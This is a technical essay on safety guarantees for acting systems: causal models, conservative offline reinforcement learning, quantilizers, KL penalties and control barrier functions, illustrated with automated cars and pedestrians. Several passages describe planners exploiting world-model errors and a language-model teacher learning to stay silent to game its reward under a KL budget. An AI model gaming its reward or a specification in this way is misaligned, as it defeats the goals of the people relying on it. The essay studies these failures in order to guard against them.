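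Engineers can use structural causal models to apply these ideas to any system. Judea Pearl did much to develop these models, and Kawalec notes that he credits Haavelmo with the insight that equations can represent "hypothetical experiments" rather than statistical relations.

In a structural causal model, each variable has its own equation, which computes it from its direct causes and a noise term. An intervention, written do(X = x), deletes the equation for X, sets X to the value x and leaves the other equations unchanged. The model therefore assumes that each equation is autonomous, meaning it still holds when an intervention changes the others.

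A model of a town has three variables: street width, car speed and the distance at which people step out in front of a car. For simplicity, only street width is random.

- Width: half the streets are narrow and half are wide.
- Speed: human drivers go 6 m/s on narrow streets and 10 m/s on wide ones.
- Distance: people step out at 10 m on narrow streets, where parked cars hide them and the traffic from each other, and at 20 m on wide ones.

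In the town's records, the distance is always 2.5 × speed − 5, so people seem to give faster cars more room. This formula would also fit any further records from the same drivers. An engineer might therefore have an automated car drive at 10 m/s everywhere, since the formula predicts a distance of 20 m and the car needs only 15 m to stop.

But the car now sets its own speed, so the drivers' equation no longer applies. On narrow streets people still step out at 10 m, and the car hits them at about 7.1 m/s. In symbols,

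P(distance = 20 | speed = 10) = 1

P(distance = 20 | do(speed = 10)) = 1/2

The first line describes streets where drivers chose to go 10 m/s, which are all wide. The second describes all streets when something other than the driver sets the speed. The engineer could have found the error by comparing streets of the same width if the records had included width and some drivers had gone fast on narrow streets. The records contain no such drivers, so the engineer has to know from another source that speed does not affect the distance.

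The distribution map D(θ) is also an interventional distribution, because deploying a model replaces whatever used to make the decision:

D(θ) = P(data | do(model = θ))

The biased coin, for example, has a single equation, and the forecaster intervenes on it by choosing θ. Without a causal model, engineers learn about D(θ) one deployment at a time. A causal model divides the response into separate equations, some of which engineers may be able to measure without a deployment. In the town, they could use a tape measure to find out how far a driver can see past the parked cars.

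### Looking for relations that stay the same

Engineers often don't know which variables cause which. *Causal inference using invariant prediction* (Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen, 2015) uses the idea of autonomy to find out. If a set of variables includes all the direct causes of an outcome, the relation between them and the outcome should stay the same when other things change. The method therefore needs data from several environments, such as different towns, years or experiments.

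In the linear version, the outcome Y in every environment is

Y = γ₁X₁ + … + γₚXₚ + ε

apart from a constant, where the coefficients γ and the distribution of the noise ε are the same everywhere, and only the direct causes have coefficients other than zero. The method tries every possible set of variables. It rejects a set if no single equation with those variables fits all environments, and then reports only the variables that appear in every set it has not rejected.

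Suppose the engineer adds records from a second town, where 80% of streets are narrow and a strictly enforced speed limit keeps everyone at 6 m/s. The table shows how well each set of variables explains the distance at which people step out.

| Variables | Same relation in both towns? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | People step out at 10 m on 50% of streets in the first town and 80% in the second |
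| Speed | No | At 6 m/s the distance is always 10 m in the first town, but sometimes 20 m in the second |
| Width | Yes | 10 m on narrow streets and 20 m on wide ones |
| Speed and width | Yes | Width already explains everything |

Width is the only variable in both accepted sets, so the method reports it as a cause. It does not report speed.

With a 5% significance level, the method has at least a 95% chance of reporting no false causes. The engineer doesn't need to know what differs between the towns. The 95% guarantee holds even if the environments are too similar to be informative, but the method may then report no causes. This would happen if half the streets in the second town were narrow, as in the first, because the empty set would pass too. If the method doesn't report a variable, that is therefore not evidence that the variable has no effect.

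Peters and colleagues also tested the method on real data, including experiments in which biologists switched off genes. In one example, a gene's activity varied more in the experiments than in ordinary cells, so the empty set failed the test. Once the researchers accounted for a second gene's activity, they found no significant difference. The second gene is therefore a plausible cause, though other sets might also pass.

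Two of the method's assumptions matter especially for systems that influence their surroundings. First, the differences between environments must not directly change the equation that determines the outcome. If people in the second town have learned that cars always yield, they may step out at 8 m on narrow streets, and then even the true cause fails the test. Second, the basic method assumes that no feedback loop includes the outcome. If the company sets the car's speed according to how close people step out, and people respond to the speed, the data contain such a loop. Engineers can sometimes avoid this by treating each month's speed and distance as separate variables, so that causes always come before effects. Peters and colleagues left general feedback as an open question.

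### What a robust agent must have learned

Richens and Everitt (2024) prove in *Robust agents learn causal world models* that an agent must have learned a causal model of its environment if it makes the best decision under a large enough set of changes to that environment. A developer therefore can't avoid causal models by training an agent to cope with every change. For all the variables that affect the agent's success, its decisions alone are enough to work out which variables cause which, and with what probabilities. If its decisions fall slightly short of the best, the recovered model is approximate, and its error grows in proportion to the shortfall.

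A small example, adapted from *Causal Discovery with Adaptable AI Agents* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025), shows how the proof works. An agent guesses whether a road is icy, scoring 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. In cold weather the road is icy 70% of the time, so the agent guesses "icy". An experimenter then tells the agent that the weather is cold with probability q, and that otherwise a crew has cleared the road. The chance of ice is now 0.7q, so the best guess switches from "icy" to "clear" when 0.7q = 0.5, or q = 5/7. An observer who sees only the guesses can find this switching point and calculate 0.5/(5/7) = 0.7. In warm weather the chance of ice is only 10%, so the agent guesses "clear". To make the guess switch, the experimenter tells the agent that the weather is warm with probability q, and that otherwise someone has covered the road with ice. The chance of ice is now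 1 − 0.9q, so the guess switches at q = 5/9, and the observer calculates 1 − 0.5/(5/9) = 0.1. The difference between 0.7 and 0.1 shows that the weather affects the ice.

The theorem holds for almost all decision problems that meet its assumptions, but those assumptions are strong:

- The agent must do well under every mixture of local interventions, which change a variable without regard to the values of the others, on every variable in the environment.
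- The agent knows which change has occurred.
- The best decision depends on the environment, so that no single decision is always right.
- The agent's decision does not affect the environment. The guess about the ice, for example, leaves the road as it was.

The last assumption excludes most systems that act. Richens and Everitt expected that others could remove it, and Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025), in *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*, proved a version of the result for agents whose actions affect their environment. However, the algorithm in their shorter paper recovers the probabilities for every variable except those that the agent's decision directly affects, and this gap matters for safety. For example, if a car's speed directly affects how people step out, the algorithm does not recover that relation.

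Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, take a different approach. Their agent pursues sequences of up to n goals, and its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible. If P is the true probability that an action leads to some next state, then one can recover P from the agent's choices with an error of at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

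With n = 101 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most 0.075 for an event with probability 0.5. For an event with probability 0.001, it is at most 0.0047, which still allows the recovered probability to be zero or nearly six times the true value. A very capable agent may therefore know little about rare events, including rare accidents. The paper also proves that an agent concerned only with the next step need not have learned any model of this kind.

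Later results relax the assumption that the agent observes everything and never acts at random. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) covers both cases, but the model one can recover from a randomized agent is less accurate. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) requires only that the agent do well on average over a set of tasks. In fully observed environments, this is enough to recover approximately what happens when the agent takes a given action, but not what would have happened in the same case if it had acted differently. Nayebi also points out that no theorem of this type can show that an agent makes distinctions its tasks never test.

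These theorems show what an agent's choices reveal but leave open how the agent computes them. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) makes a related objection, arguing that the view that reasoning requires a world model confuses the information a system has with the computation it performs. Experiments also suggest that developers don't always have to supply the causal structure. In *Learning Implicit Causal World Models from Multi-Agent Demonstrations* (2026), a model without a causal graph did as well in new conditions as a model with one when both could observe the whole environment. The correct graph helped when they could observe only part of it.

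The theorems are hard to use for verification, mainly because they assume that an agent is robust and conclude that it has learned a model, while a safety case has to establish the robustness. They are more useful for showing when training can't guarantee robustness. If the training data can't reveal whether speed affects the distance at which people step out, no training method can ensure that the car will adapt well to every change in speed or in that distance. Engineers would have to add experiments or outside knowledge.

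### Guarantees cover the interventions in the model

A causal world model lets a verifier check a policy π that nobody has deployed, by calculating

P(the specification holds | do(policy = π))

The result is valid for policy π only if the model contains everything that π changes. The town model contains the car's speed, so a verifier can use the model to check any rule for choosing speeds, such as 7.5 m/s on narrow streets and 10 m/s on wide ones. The car needs 9.4 m to stop from 7.5 m/s, so this rule is safe. But suppose an update also adds a sign on the hood to show people that the car has seen them. The model has no variable for the sign, so the proof doesn't cover the updated car, even if it drives at the same speeds.

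A guarantee for an acting system should state which variables the system may set and which equations must stay the same when it does. Engineers can then check each update, and each change from outside, against this list. *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* (2026) represents outside changes as interventions on a causal model, so planners can evaluate a policy under each change they specify.

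If engineers are unsure about an equation, they can use a set of models instead of one. *Evaluating and Learning Robust Bandit Policies Under Uncertain Causal Mechanisms* (Avery, Pendse and Jensen, 2026) reports that this approach evaluated policies more accurately than traditional methods, especially when the range of possible mechanisms was wide. The method also finds the best policy if the model is specified well enough. *Distributionally Robust Causal Abstractions* (2025) applies a similar idea to simplified models, which must agree with the detailed model across a limited set of environments, not just one.

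In the town, engineers may know only that people on narrow streets step out between 8 and 10 m ahead of a car. A car that must be safe over the whole range can go at most 6.8 m/s there, compared with 7.8 m/s if the distance is known to be 10 m.

### When people learn

So far, the car has changed the inputs to an equation. A system is harder to model when its presence changes the equation itself, as happens when pedestrians learn. Richens and Everitt note that many methods for discovering causes assume independent mechanisms, meaning that changing one equation doesn't change the others. They add that this is equivalent to assuming that no agents are present in the process that generates the data. Agents, in their sense, would change their behavior if they knew that its consequences had changed. A pedestrian who learns that cars now always yield is such an agent, so the equation for stepping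 out depends on the car's whole policy, including what it would do in situations that have not yet come up.

Lucas's answer was to make the changing behavior part of the model. Let b be the share of cars that people expect to yield, and suppose that they step out at a distance of

22 − 10b

meters. Human drivers yield half the time, so b starts at 0.5 and people step out at 17 m. Then a company replaces all the traffic with automated cars that always yield. Each week, b moves a tenth of the way toward 1. After four weeks people step out at 15.3 m, and a car that needs 15 m to stop is still safe. After five weeks the distance is just under 15 m, and it eventually approaches 12 m.

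A model without b treats 17 m as a fixed property of the street. A one-month trial that counted only collisions would not reveal the error, because the car could still stop in time. A model with b predicts the whole decline, because it represents the learning that looked like a change in the equation as a change in a variable. Engineers could use it to see in advance that 10 m/s will become unsafe.

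Including b, what people expect, in the description of the environment also restores an assumption of the theorems about capable agents, which require that the environment's probabilities don't change over time. If b is left out, those probabilities change as people learn. The car can't observe b, however. Nayebi's results cover hidden variables, but they imply only that an agent must track those that matter for its tasks. If every test lasts less than a month, an agent can pass them all without having learned anything about b.

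Engineers need data from more than one policy over the same period to estimate the new equations, so that they can separate the effect of yielding from other changes. They could have the cars yield to people waiting at the curb more often in some neighborhoods than in others, while still stopping everywhere for anyone already in the road. They would then compare the neighborhoods over several months. The comparison would be imperfect, because people who walk through several neighborhoods would bring expectations formed in one to the others.

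The new equations may also change. A widely reported accident could lower b overnight, and a popular video of people stopping cars for fun could raise it faster than a tenth of the way each week. Expectations may not be the main cause of changes in behavior. *The Importance of Social and Government Learning in Ex Ante Policy Evaluation* (2019) points out that people can change how they act for reasons unrelated to what they expect from a policy. Engineers could add variables for news and fashion, but Haavelmo observed that one can always look for a more basic system behind any set of relations, and he called the choice of where to stop "an art".

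For a safety guarantee, the choice of model can depend on what the proof needs. Since b is a share, it can't exceed 1, so the distance in this example, 22 − 10b, can't fall below 12 m, however quickly people learn. A car that never drives faster than 8.7 m/s can stop within 12 m, so its guarantee holds from the first day and doesn't depend on the learning rate or on what is in the news. The guarantee still depends on the formula, and it fails if people who are certain that a car will yield begin to step out at 10 m.

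## Planning that stays where the model has evidence

If engineers don't know how people will respond to a speed that nobody has driven, they can have the car avoid that speed. Researchers have developed this idea furthest in offline reinforcement learning, where a system learns a policy from a fixed set of records and can't try anything out. The situations and actions in those records are called the data support. A world model trained on them is usually accurate inside the support but may be badly wrong outside it.

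### Why planners find a model's errors

A planner compares many plans and picks the one with the highest predicted value. A plan can rank first because it is good or because the model overestimates its value. Suppose 1,000 plans each have a true value of 10. The model's estimates have a typical error of 1 for the 900 plans inside the data support and 5 for the 100 outside it. The highest estimate will be about 13 inside the support and about 22 outside it. The planner will therefore almost always choose a plan outside the support, and the result will be worth 10 instead of the predicted 22.

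*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) defines model exploitation as a case where the model ranks one policy above another that is actually better. The paper proves that if policies can vary continuously, then apart from trivial cases, a model either matches the true ranking of all policies exactly or reverses at least one pair. This holds even among nearly optimal policies.

Many reversals are too small to matter, so the paper also calculates how far ahead one can plan without a reversal larger than ε. Let each step earn between 0 and 1, and let δ be the largest error in the probability the model gives to any event in the next step. The safe horizon, in steps, is

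H = (1 + ε + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)) / 2

With ε = 1, the horizon is 11 steps for δ = 0.01 and 101 steps for δ = 0.0001. Making the model a hundred times more accurate therefore extends the horizon only about ninefold.

The problem persists in current world models for robots. In several training runs for *PlayWorld* (2026), the robot's policy partly collapsed into actions that made no sense in reality but earned high reward in the model. Other runs produced real improvements despite the model's errors.

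### A price on uncertainty

Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, make the planner pay for relying on doubtful predictions. Their algorithm has three steps:

1. Train several neural networks on the records. Each predicts the next state and the reward, along with a standard deviation for its own prediction.
2. For each state s and action a, let u(s, a) be the largest standard deviation that any of the networks gives.
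3. Search for the best policy in the learned model, with the reward r replaced by r − λu.

The penalty depends on the estimated error, so a policy may leave the region covered by the data where that estimate stays low. In one test, the records showed a simulated cheetah running, and the new task was to jump while running. The best run in the records scored 1,809 on this task, while MOPO's policy averaged 4,017.

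The method also has a performance bound. Let η(π) be the true return of a policy π, and let U(π) be the total of u that π accumulates in the model, with later steps counting less. If u is at least as large as the model's error everywhere, and λ is large enough to convert that error into lost return, the policy π̂ that MOPO finds satisfies

η(π̂) ≥ η(π) − 2λU(π), for every policy π

π̂ does nearly as well as any policy that stays where the model is reliable. The factor of 2 arises because the model may underestimate π's return by up to λU(π), and the penalty subtracts another λU(π).

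In the earlier town, human drivers never exceeded 6 m/s on narrow streets. Suppose a car earns 6 points for driving down such a street at 6 m/s and 10 points at 10 m/s, and loses 100 points for a collision. Someone steps out 10 m ahead in 30% of passes, and the car can stop in time from 6 m/s but not from 10 m/s. The model, however, extrapolates the drivers' formula, so it predicts that people will leave a faster car more room and that neither speed leads to collisions. Let u be an upper limit on the error in the predicted probability of a collision, and let λ be 100, the penalty for a collision.

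| Speed | Predicted value | u | Value after penalty | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 m/s | 6 | 0.01 | 5 | 6 |
| 10 m/s | 10 | 0.50 | −40 | −20 |

Without the penalty, the planner chooses 10 m/s and loses 20 points per pass on average. With it, the planner chooses 6 m/s, and the bound guarantees a true value of at least 6 − 2 × 100 × 0.01 = 4.

The guarantee requires a u that never underestimates the error. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that the u they compute "lacks theoretical guarantees", and they adjust λ by hand.

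### Unknown regions as a dead end

*MOReL* (Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues, 2020) uses a cutoff instead of a graded penalty. It calls a pair of state and action known if the model's error there is guaranteed to be at most α. In practice, it checks whether the predictions of four networks differ by less than a threshold. In the model, every unknown pair leads to an absorbing state called HALT, which the system can never leave and where each step earns a large negative reward. The planner learns to avoid actions that lead to HALT, but the real system does not halt if it reaches an unknown pair.

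If rewards lie between −R and R, and each step in HALT earns −R, the true value of any policy falls short of its value in this pessimistic model by at most

2γRα / (1 − γ)²

plus a term for errors about the starting state. Here γ is the weight of each step relative to the one before. With R = 1, γ = 0.99 and α = 0.001, the possible shortfall is about 20 on a scale from −100 to 100. An error of one in a thousand per step is therefore still too large for a tight guarantee.

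In tests on simulated robots, a planner without HALT often improved at first and then got worse after a few hundred updates, while performance with HALT rose almost steadily. Kidambi and colleagues attribute the decline to the planner exploiting errors in the model. They also prove that when the best policy goes outside what the data cover, no method that uses only those data can avoid some loss in the worst case.

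Yu and colleagues see an advantage in how their softer penalty lets a policy take a few risky actions and then return to familiar states. This is a drawback for a safety guarantee if one of those actions can do irreversible harm.

### What recent experiments measure

Both ideas are still in use. *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) adapts MOPO's penalty for real robots. *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that its cutoff amounts to planning with MOReL's absorbing state.

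*Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (Ni, Derman and colleagues, 2025) compares many methods on twelve standard datasets from simulated walking and running robots, using a scale where 0 corresponds to random actions and 100 to an expert. MOPO averages 70.3, and the best method with built-in caution, VIPO, averages 83.6. The paper's own method, NEUBAY, averages 80.1 without any penalty.

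The NEUBAY paper illustrates the drawback of caution with two slot machines. The first pays out half the time, and the records contain only plays of that machine. If the penalty for uncertainty is large enough, a cautious system always plays the first machine, even if the second would pay every time. NEUBAY instead treats each of 100 trained networks as a possible world and learns a policy that finds out which world it is in. It tries the second machine briefly and then settles on the better one.

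That is sensible when a bad try costs a coin, but not when it could injure a pedestrian. Even NEUBAY accounts for the limits of its data by cutting off a simulated run when uncertainty exceeds the highest level found in the records. Adding a small penalty made little difference on average, while a very large one reduced the average score from 80.1 to 57.4. On one dataset, however, a penalty raised the score from 54.2 to 105.8.

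These scores are weak evidence about safety because they measure average reward, which is a poor guide to rare accidents. Ni and colleagues also choose some settings by testing the finished policy in the true environment. This is common in the field, but engineers who must show that a car is safe before it drives can't do it. In medicine, *Reinforcement Learning based control of Cancer Chemotherapy treatments* (2026) observes that MOPO often fails to match expert performance even when the records contain it.

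The penalties may not work by detecting model errors. Sims, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the learned model with the true dynamics, which reduces the penalties to zero. Performance collapsed on most tasks, although removing the model's errors should have improved it.

They trace the collapse to the short simulated runs that these methods use. Some states appear only as the last step of a run, so training uses estimates of their value but never corrects them. Training then steers the policy toward the most overrated of these states, and the estimates grow without limit. Exploiting the model could produce such estimates only if the model predicted rewards of around 100 million, but its predicted rewards stayed below 10. In these benchmarks, the penalties seem to have helped mainly by holding down inflated estimates,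 so a high score is poor evidence that u is large wherever the model is wrong.

### Staying close to a trusted policy

Another way to limit a planner is to keep it close to a policy that people already trust, such as the habits of careful drivers. Jessica Taylor, who worked at the AI safety institute MIRI, proposed a simple version called a quantilizer, which the institute summarized in its announcement *New paper* (2015). A quantilizer ranks the trusted policy's possible actions by predicted value and picks at random from the best fraction q, keeping their relative probabilities under that policy.

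No action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was under the trusted policy. For any cost that is never negative, it follows that

expected cost of the quantilizer ≤ (expected cost of the trusted policy) / q

If the trusted policy has an expected cost of 0.001, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 has an expected cost of at most 0.01. The worst case occurs when all the costly actions are in the top tenth. Engineers don't need to know which actions are costly or estimate u, as long as they know the trusted policy's expected cost.

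The bound weakens when a system chooses repeatedly. Three successive choices with q = 0.1 can make a harmful sequence 1,000 times as likely. Engineers can avoid this by applying the rule once to whole plans.

*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) shows that the guarantee also fails if actions can have unlimited hidden benefits as well as hidden costs. The trusted policy may then have a low average cost only because large benefits offset large harms, and a quantilizer could keep the harms and lose the benefits. In three simulated games with a flawed score, Carey's quantilizers did better than a system that maximized the score. But they clearly beat plain imitation of the human players in only one game and did somewhat worse in the other two.

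### When the trusted policy is itself a prediction

Developers of language models usually apply a penalty based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the new policy and the base policy. This is the average, over the new policy's actions, of the logarithm of how many times more likely the new policy makes each action than the base policy does. The base policy is typically a model that predicts what people would write. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that staying close to such a model does not keep a system's behavior close to what people would do.

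Suppose a careful driver would never pull out in front of a tram. An imitator of this driver that has little data on trams gives pulling out a probability of 1 in 1,000. A policy that always pulls out then has a divergence from the imitator of ln 1,000 ≈ 6.9 nats (natural-log units). A budget of 10 nats allows this policy, even though its divergence from the real driver is infinite.

Cohen and colleagues prove a general version for an idealized imitator that considers every computable explanation of its data. Once something unprecedented but simple to describe has happened, some policy can earn nearly the maximum reward while diverging only slightly from the imitator. The divergence is at most about the length of a program that describes the event, the reward and one further number. This limit rises extremely slowly with more training data, because unprecedented events that are simple to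 describe keep occurring.

They also ran an experiment in which a language model played a teacher and earned reward when a simulated student's replies sounded positive. With a budget of 20 nats per conversation, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, which counted as neutral and earned the teacher half the maximum reward. Silence used much of the budget in the first few turns but little after that, because the base model then predicted more silence. An automated judge preferred the base model's teaching in 88.7% of comparisons. The systems were too weak to test the theorem directly, but the experiment shows that simple behavior can use little of the budget when the base model is an imitator, even if hardly any real teacher would behave that way.

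An earlier paper, *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations* (2022), found a related fault. If the imitator is overconfident far from the demonstrations, the penalty can pull a policy toward the imitator's poor guesses.

As an alternative, Cohen and colleagues propose an imitator that gives each action the lowest probability that any plausible model of the driver gives it. The remaining probability is the chance that the imitator asks a human for help. If three plausible models give the tram maneuver probabilities of 0.01, 0.001 and 0, the imitator gives it 0, and no finite budget permits the maneuver. With high probability, a constraint based on this imitator is at least as strict as one based on the real driver. However, Cohen and colleagues had no practical way to compute such an imitator, and the system would sometimes have to wait for a human.

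### Confident errors, familiar dangers and new responses

Estimates of uncertainty are least reliable far from the data, where planning depends on them most. In the town, all the networks may extrapolate the same wrong formula with little estimated uncertainty. If u at 10 m/s is 0.02 instead of 0.50, the value after the penalty is 8, and the planner chooses a speed at which people get hit. Yu and colleagues warn that without reliable estimates, a policy may behave unpredictably in new situations.

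One answer is to look for the model's errors deliberately. In *Coupled Local and Global World Models for Efficient First Order RL*, Amigo, Khorrambakht and colleagues (2026) trained policies to exploit their world model, ran those policies on the real robot and added the results to the training data. For a humanoid robot that lifts a box, they did this seven times, which supplied 4.4 of the 20.9 hours of data. A car company can't do the same on public streets, because a policy that exploits the model's errors may cause a collision. In *RENEW*, Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy (2026) instead use human preferences between simulated runs to correct the model where it is most uncertain. This relies on people's good intuitions about physics, which probably help less in judging how pedestrians would treat an unfamiliar kind of car.

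A familiar situation can also be dangerous. Suppose that in another town, drivers often go 10 m/s on narrow streets and hit someone once in 1,000 passes. The model predicts this accurately, so u is close to zero. Driving at 10 m/s has a predicted value of 10 − 0.1 = 9.9 points, so the planner chooses it over driving slowly, which earns 6. The penalty is working as intended, because it covers errors in the model, not harm. Yu and colleagues treat reward design as a separate problem. To make the planner choose the slower speed, engineers would have to deduct more than 4,000 points for a collision or impose a hard constraint.

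People's responses to a new policy are harder to cover, and neither MOPO nor MOReL addresses them. Their proofs assume that the same action in the same state always has the same probabilities of leading to each next state. Human drivers in the records yielded to pedestrians thousands of times, so u is small whenever the car yields. But the records include no car that always yields, and an estimate made for one state and one action at a time can't detect this. Similarly, if nobody attacked the old system, the model may confidently predict that nobody will attack the new one.

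Engineers could add people's expectations to the state description. In the earlier example, b is the share of cars that people expect to yield, and it was 0.5 when humans drove. A policy that raises b to 0.9 would then leave the data support, and a good u would penalize it. But the records don't contain b, so engineers would have to estimate it from surveys or behavior. *WoVR* (2026) updates its world model repeatedly as the policy changes. A similar method could learn people's responses from new data, but only after the car had begun to cause them.

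Quantilizers have the same weakness, because the trusted policy's cost of 0.001 comes from a time when people were responding to that policy. Limiting the total departure from human driving gives more protection. If human drivers yield half the time, a car that always yields diverges from them by ln 2 ≈ 0.69 nats per encounter. A budget of 0.7 nats per encounter would let it always yield, and pedestrians would learn to count on it. With a budget of 20 nats for its whole service life, a car that was always yielding would run out after 28 encounters. After that, it would have to yield about as often as human drivers do. Pedestrians would then have little new to learn, but the car could hardly be more considerate than the drivers it replaced.

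## Keeping the operating domain itself invariant

Limiting how far a system departs from past behavior makes surprising responses less likely, but it doesn't show that conditions will stay within the operating domain. Engineers can try to show this by treating those conditions as something to control, like the temperature of a reactor. They then need a controlled invariant set, which is a set of states that the system can stay in forever with the right actions.

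*Control Barrier Functions* (Ames, Coogan and colleagues, 2019) traces the idea to the 1940s, when Nagumo found the exact condition under which a system without controls never leaves a set. Jean-Pierre Aubin's viability theory extended this to systems with controls. Its central object is the viability kernel, the largest controlled invariant set within the acceptable states.

### A braking car

Suppose a car drives at v m/s toward a stationary obstacle d meters ahead. To keep the numbers simple, its brakes act at once and slow it by up to 5 m/s². Every state with d ≥ 0 is acceptable, because the car hasn't hit anything yet. But from 10 m/s the car needs 10 m to stop, so if it is only 5 m away, it will hit the obstacle whatever it does. The viability kernel leaves such states out. It contains the states where

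h = d − v²/10

is at least 0, meaning that the car still has room to stop.

A function like h is a control barrier function if, in every state, some available action satisfies

rate of change of h ≥ −α(h)

where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. Well inside the set, h may fall quickly, but at the boundary it may not fall at all. Ames and colleagues prove that a controller that always satisfies this condition keeps the system in the set. They also prove a converse for bounded sets with smooth boundaries. If any controller can keep the system inside, some action always satisfies the condition there, so the condition asks for no more than safety requires.

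If the car accelerates at a, h changes at a rate of −v − va/5. With α(h) = 0.5h, the condition becomes a ≤ 2.5h/v − 5. A safety filter checks each action that a planner proposes and replaces any that breaks the condition with the closest action that satisfies it. *Representing Differential Inclusions as Monads* (2026) gives the current form of this rule, which also respects the limits of the brakes and engine. The table shows the filter's effect on a car moving at 10 m/s whose planner proposes to accelerate at 1 m/s².

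| Distance (m) | h (m) | Highest permitted acceleration (m/s²) | Action after the filter (m/s²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 40 | 5 | 1 |
| 30 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| 20 | 10 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| 10 | 0 | −5 | −5 |

As with the guards Bloomfield and Rushby favor, the proof relies on the filter and the model of the car, not on the planner.

To find h, engineers can choose a backup maneuver, calculate what would happen if the car began it now, and let h be the smallest margin during the maneuver. For full braking, the smallest distance to the obstacle is d − v²/10, which is the h used here.

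When a filter enforces several limits, they may conflict. Suppose the obstacle requires the car to brake at 4 m/s² or more, but a truck close behind makes it unsafe to brake at more than 3 m/s². No action satisfies both limits. *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems* (Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) gives tests for linear systems that identify regions where the filter always has a permitted action.

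### Making congestion part of the state

The obstacle stays where it is, but an operating condition may respond to the system. Let e be the congestion in a district, and suppose that a safety guarantee for a fleet of robotaxis holds only while e is at most 1. The fleet causes part of the congestion, whose next value is

e′ = 0.9e + 0.2u + w

where u runs from 0 (no robotaxis on the road) to 1 (the whole fleet), and w is the effect of everything else.

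Suppose w never exceeds 0.1. If congestion reaches 1, the company can take all its cars off the road, and the next value is at most 0.9 + 0.1 = 1. The states with e ≤ 1 therefore form a controlled invariant set. At e = 0.8, the next value is at most 0.72 + 0.2u + 0.1, so the company may use u up to 0.9. The general rule is u ≤ 4.5(1 − e).

This rule lets the system use up the whole margin in one step. *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions* (2025) describes a version in which a setting s caps the share of the margin that the system may use in each step. With s = 0.5, congestion may rise from 0.8 to at most 0.9, so u can be at most 0.4.

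Even if the company can hold the limit, it may not be able to run its service. If w stays at 0.1, the general rule soon takes all the robotaxis off the road and keeps them off. Someone who wants the fleet gone could cause this by blocking lanes with trucks, without breaking the guarantee. If w stays at 0.05 but the rule has to allow for 0.1, congestion settles at 0.95 and the company can use only 22.5% of its fleet.

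Suppose w can stay at 0.15. Congestion then rises toward 0.15/0.1 = 1.5 even at u = 0. Starting from empty roads, it passes 1 in the eleventh step. The viability kernel is empty, so no method of controlling the fleet can guarantee that congestion stays within the limit.

In general, engineers can guarantee a limit against every disturbance in W exactly when the system starts in a nonempty set C of acceptable states such that

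for every e in C, some u keeps e′ in C for every w in W

As before, W includes any adversary's actions. The company has to choose u before it knows w, so u must work even for the worst w in W.

Trimming finds the largest such set. *Viability Kernel for Ecosystem Management Models* (2009) and *Beyond Basins of Attraction* (2018) describe this method for systems without disturbances. It starts with all acceptable states, removes those from which no action guarantees that the system stays in the set for the next step, and repeats with the states that remain. If w is at most 0.1, no states are removed. If w can reach 0.15, the upper limit on e falls from 1 to 0.94, then to 0.88, and after 11 rounds no states are left.

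The intermediate sets are useful too. After five rounds, the upper limit is 0.65. If the company withdraws its fleet at 0.65, congestion will stay within the limit for at least five more steps. That is enough if peaks in other traffic last less than five steps, or if the city can close a road to private cars within that time.

### The cost of computing the set

Larger problems need a computer, and the standard method is Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, which calculates the states from which failure is unavoidable. *Safety filtering of robotic manipulation under environment uncertainty* (2025) describes the version with disturbances as a zero-sum game between a controller that tries to stay safe and an adversary that tries to cause a failure. Computers usually solve the game on a grid. With 100 values for each variable, the grid has 10,000 states for two variables and a trillion for six.

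In *Robust Viability Analysis of a Controlled Epidemiological Model*, Sepulveda Salcedo and De Lara (2017) computed such sets for dengue fever in Cali, Colombia. They asked when fumigation could keep infections at or below one in 100,000 people for 60 days, however infection rates varied within given ranges. Their model has only two state variables, the infected shares of mosquitoes and people. Fumigation can set the daily death rate of mosquitoes anywhere from 3.3% to 5%. They used 70 values each for the two state variables, the death rate and two uncertain infection rates, which gives 70⁵ ≈ 1.7 billion combinations for each day.

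Grids can also give wrong answers. According to *A Quantitative Approach to Reach-Avoid Reachability Analysis for Discrete-Time Nonlinear Control Systems* (2025), the usual algorithms guarantee a correct kernel only as the grid becomes infinitely fine, and a practical grid may classify unsafe states as safe. The paper's own method is conservative at any resolution. *Real-Time Control for Autonomous Racing Based on Viability Theory* (2017) notes that trying only some values of the disturbance weakens the adversary. For example, if w can reach 0.14 but a program tries only 0, 0.05 and 0.10, it will report that the company can hold the limit even though congestion could drift to 1.4.

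Splitting a large system into parts reduces the computation. *A Modified Riccati Transformation for Decentralized Computation of the Viability Kernel* (2013) treats one part as a disturbance to the other, which is safe but pessimistic. Suppose two companies each own half the robotaxis, and each treats the other's cars as a disturbance. Other traffic and the rival fleet each contribute at most 0.1 to w, so each company faces a w of up to 0.2 and finds an empty kernel. But the companies could stay within the limit by agreeing to withdraw their cars when congestion is high.

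### Filters inside learned models

Some dangers, such as a robot arm spilling the contents of a bag, are hard to describe with equations. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (2025) trains a world model that compresses camera images into a short list of numbers, called a latent state. A classifier learns which latent states count as failures, and an approximate reachability calculation inside the model finds actions that avoid them. *AnySafe* (2025) lets a user change what the robot must avoid while it is running by supplying an image of the new hazard.

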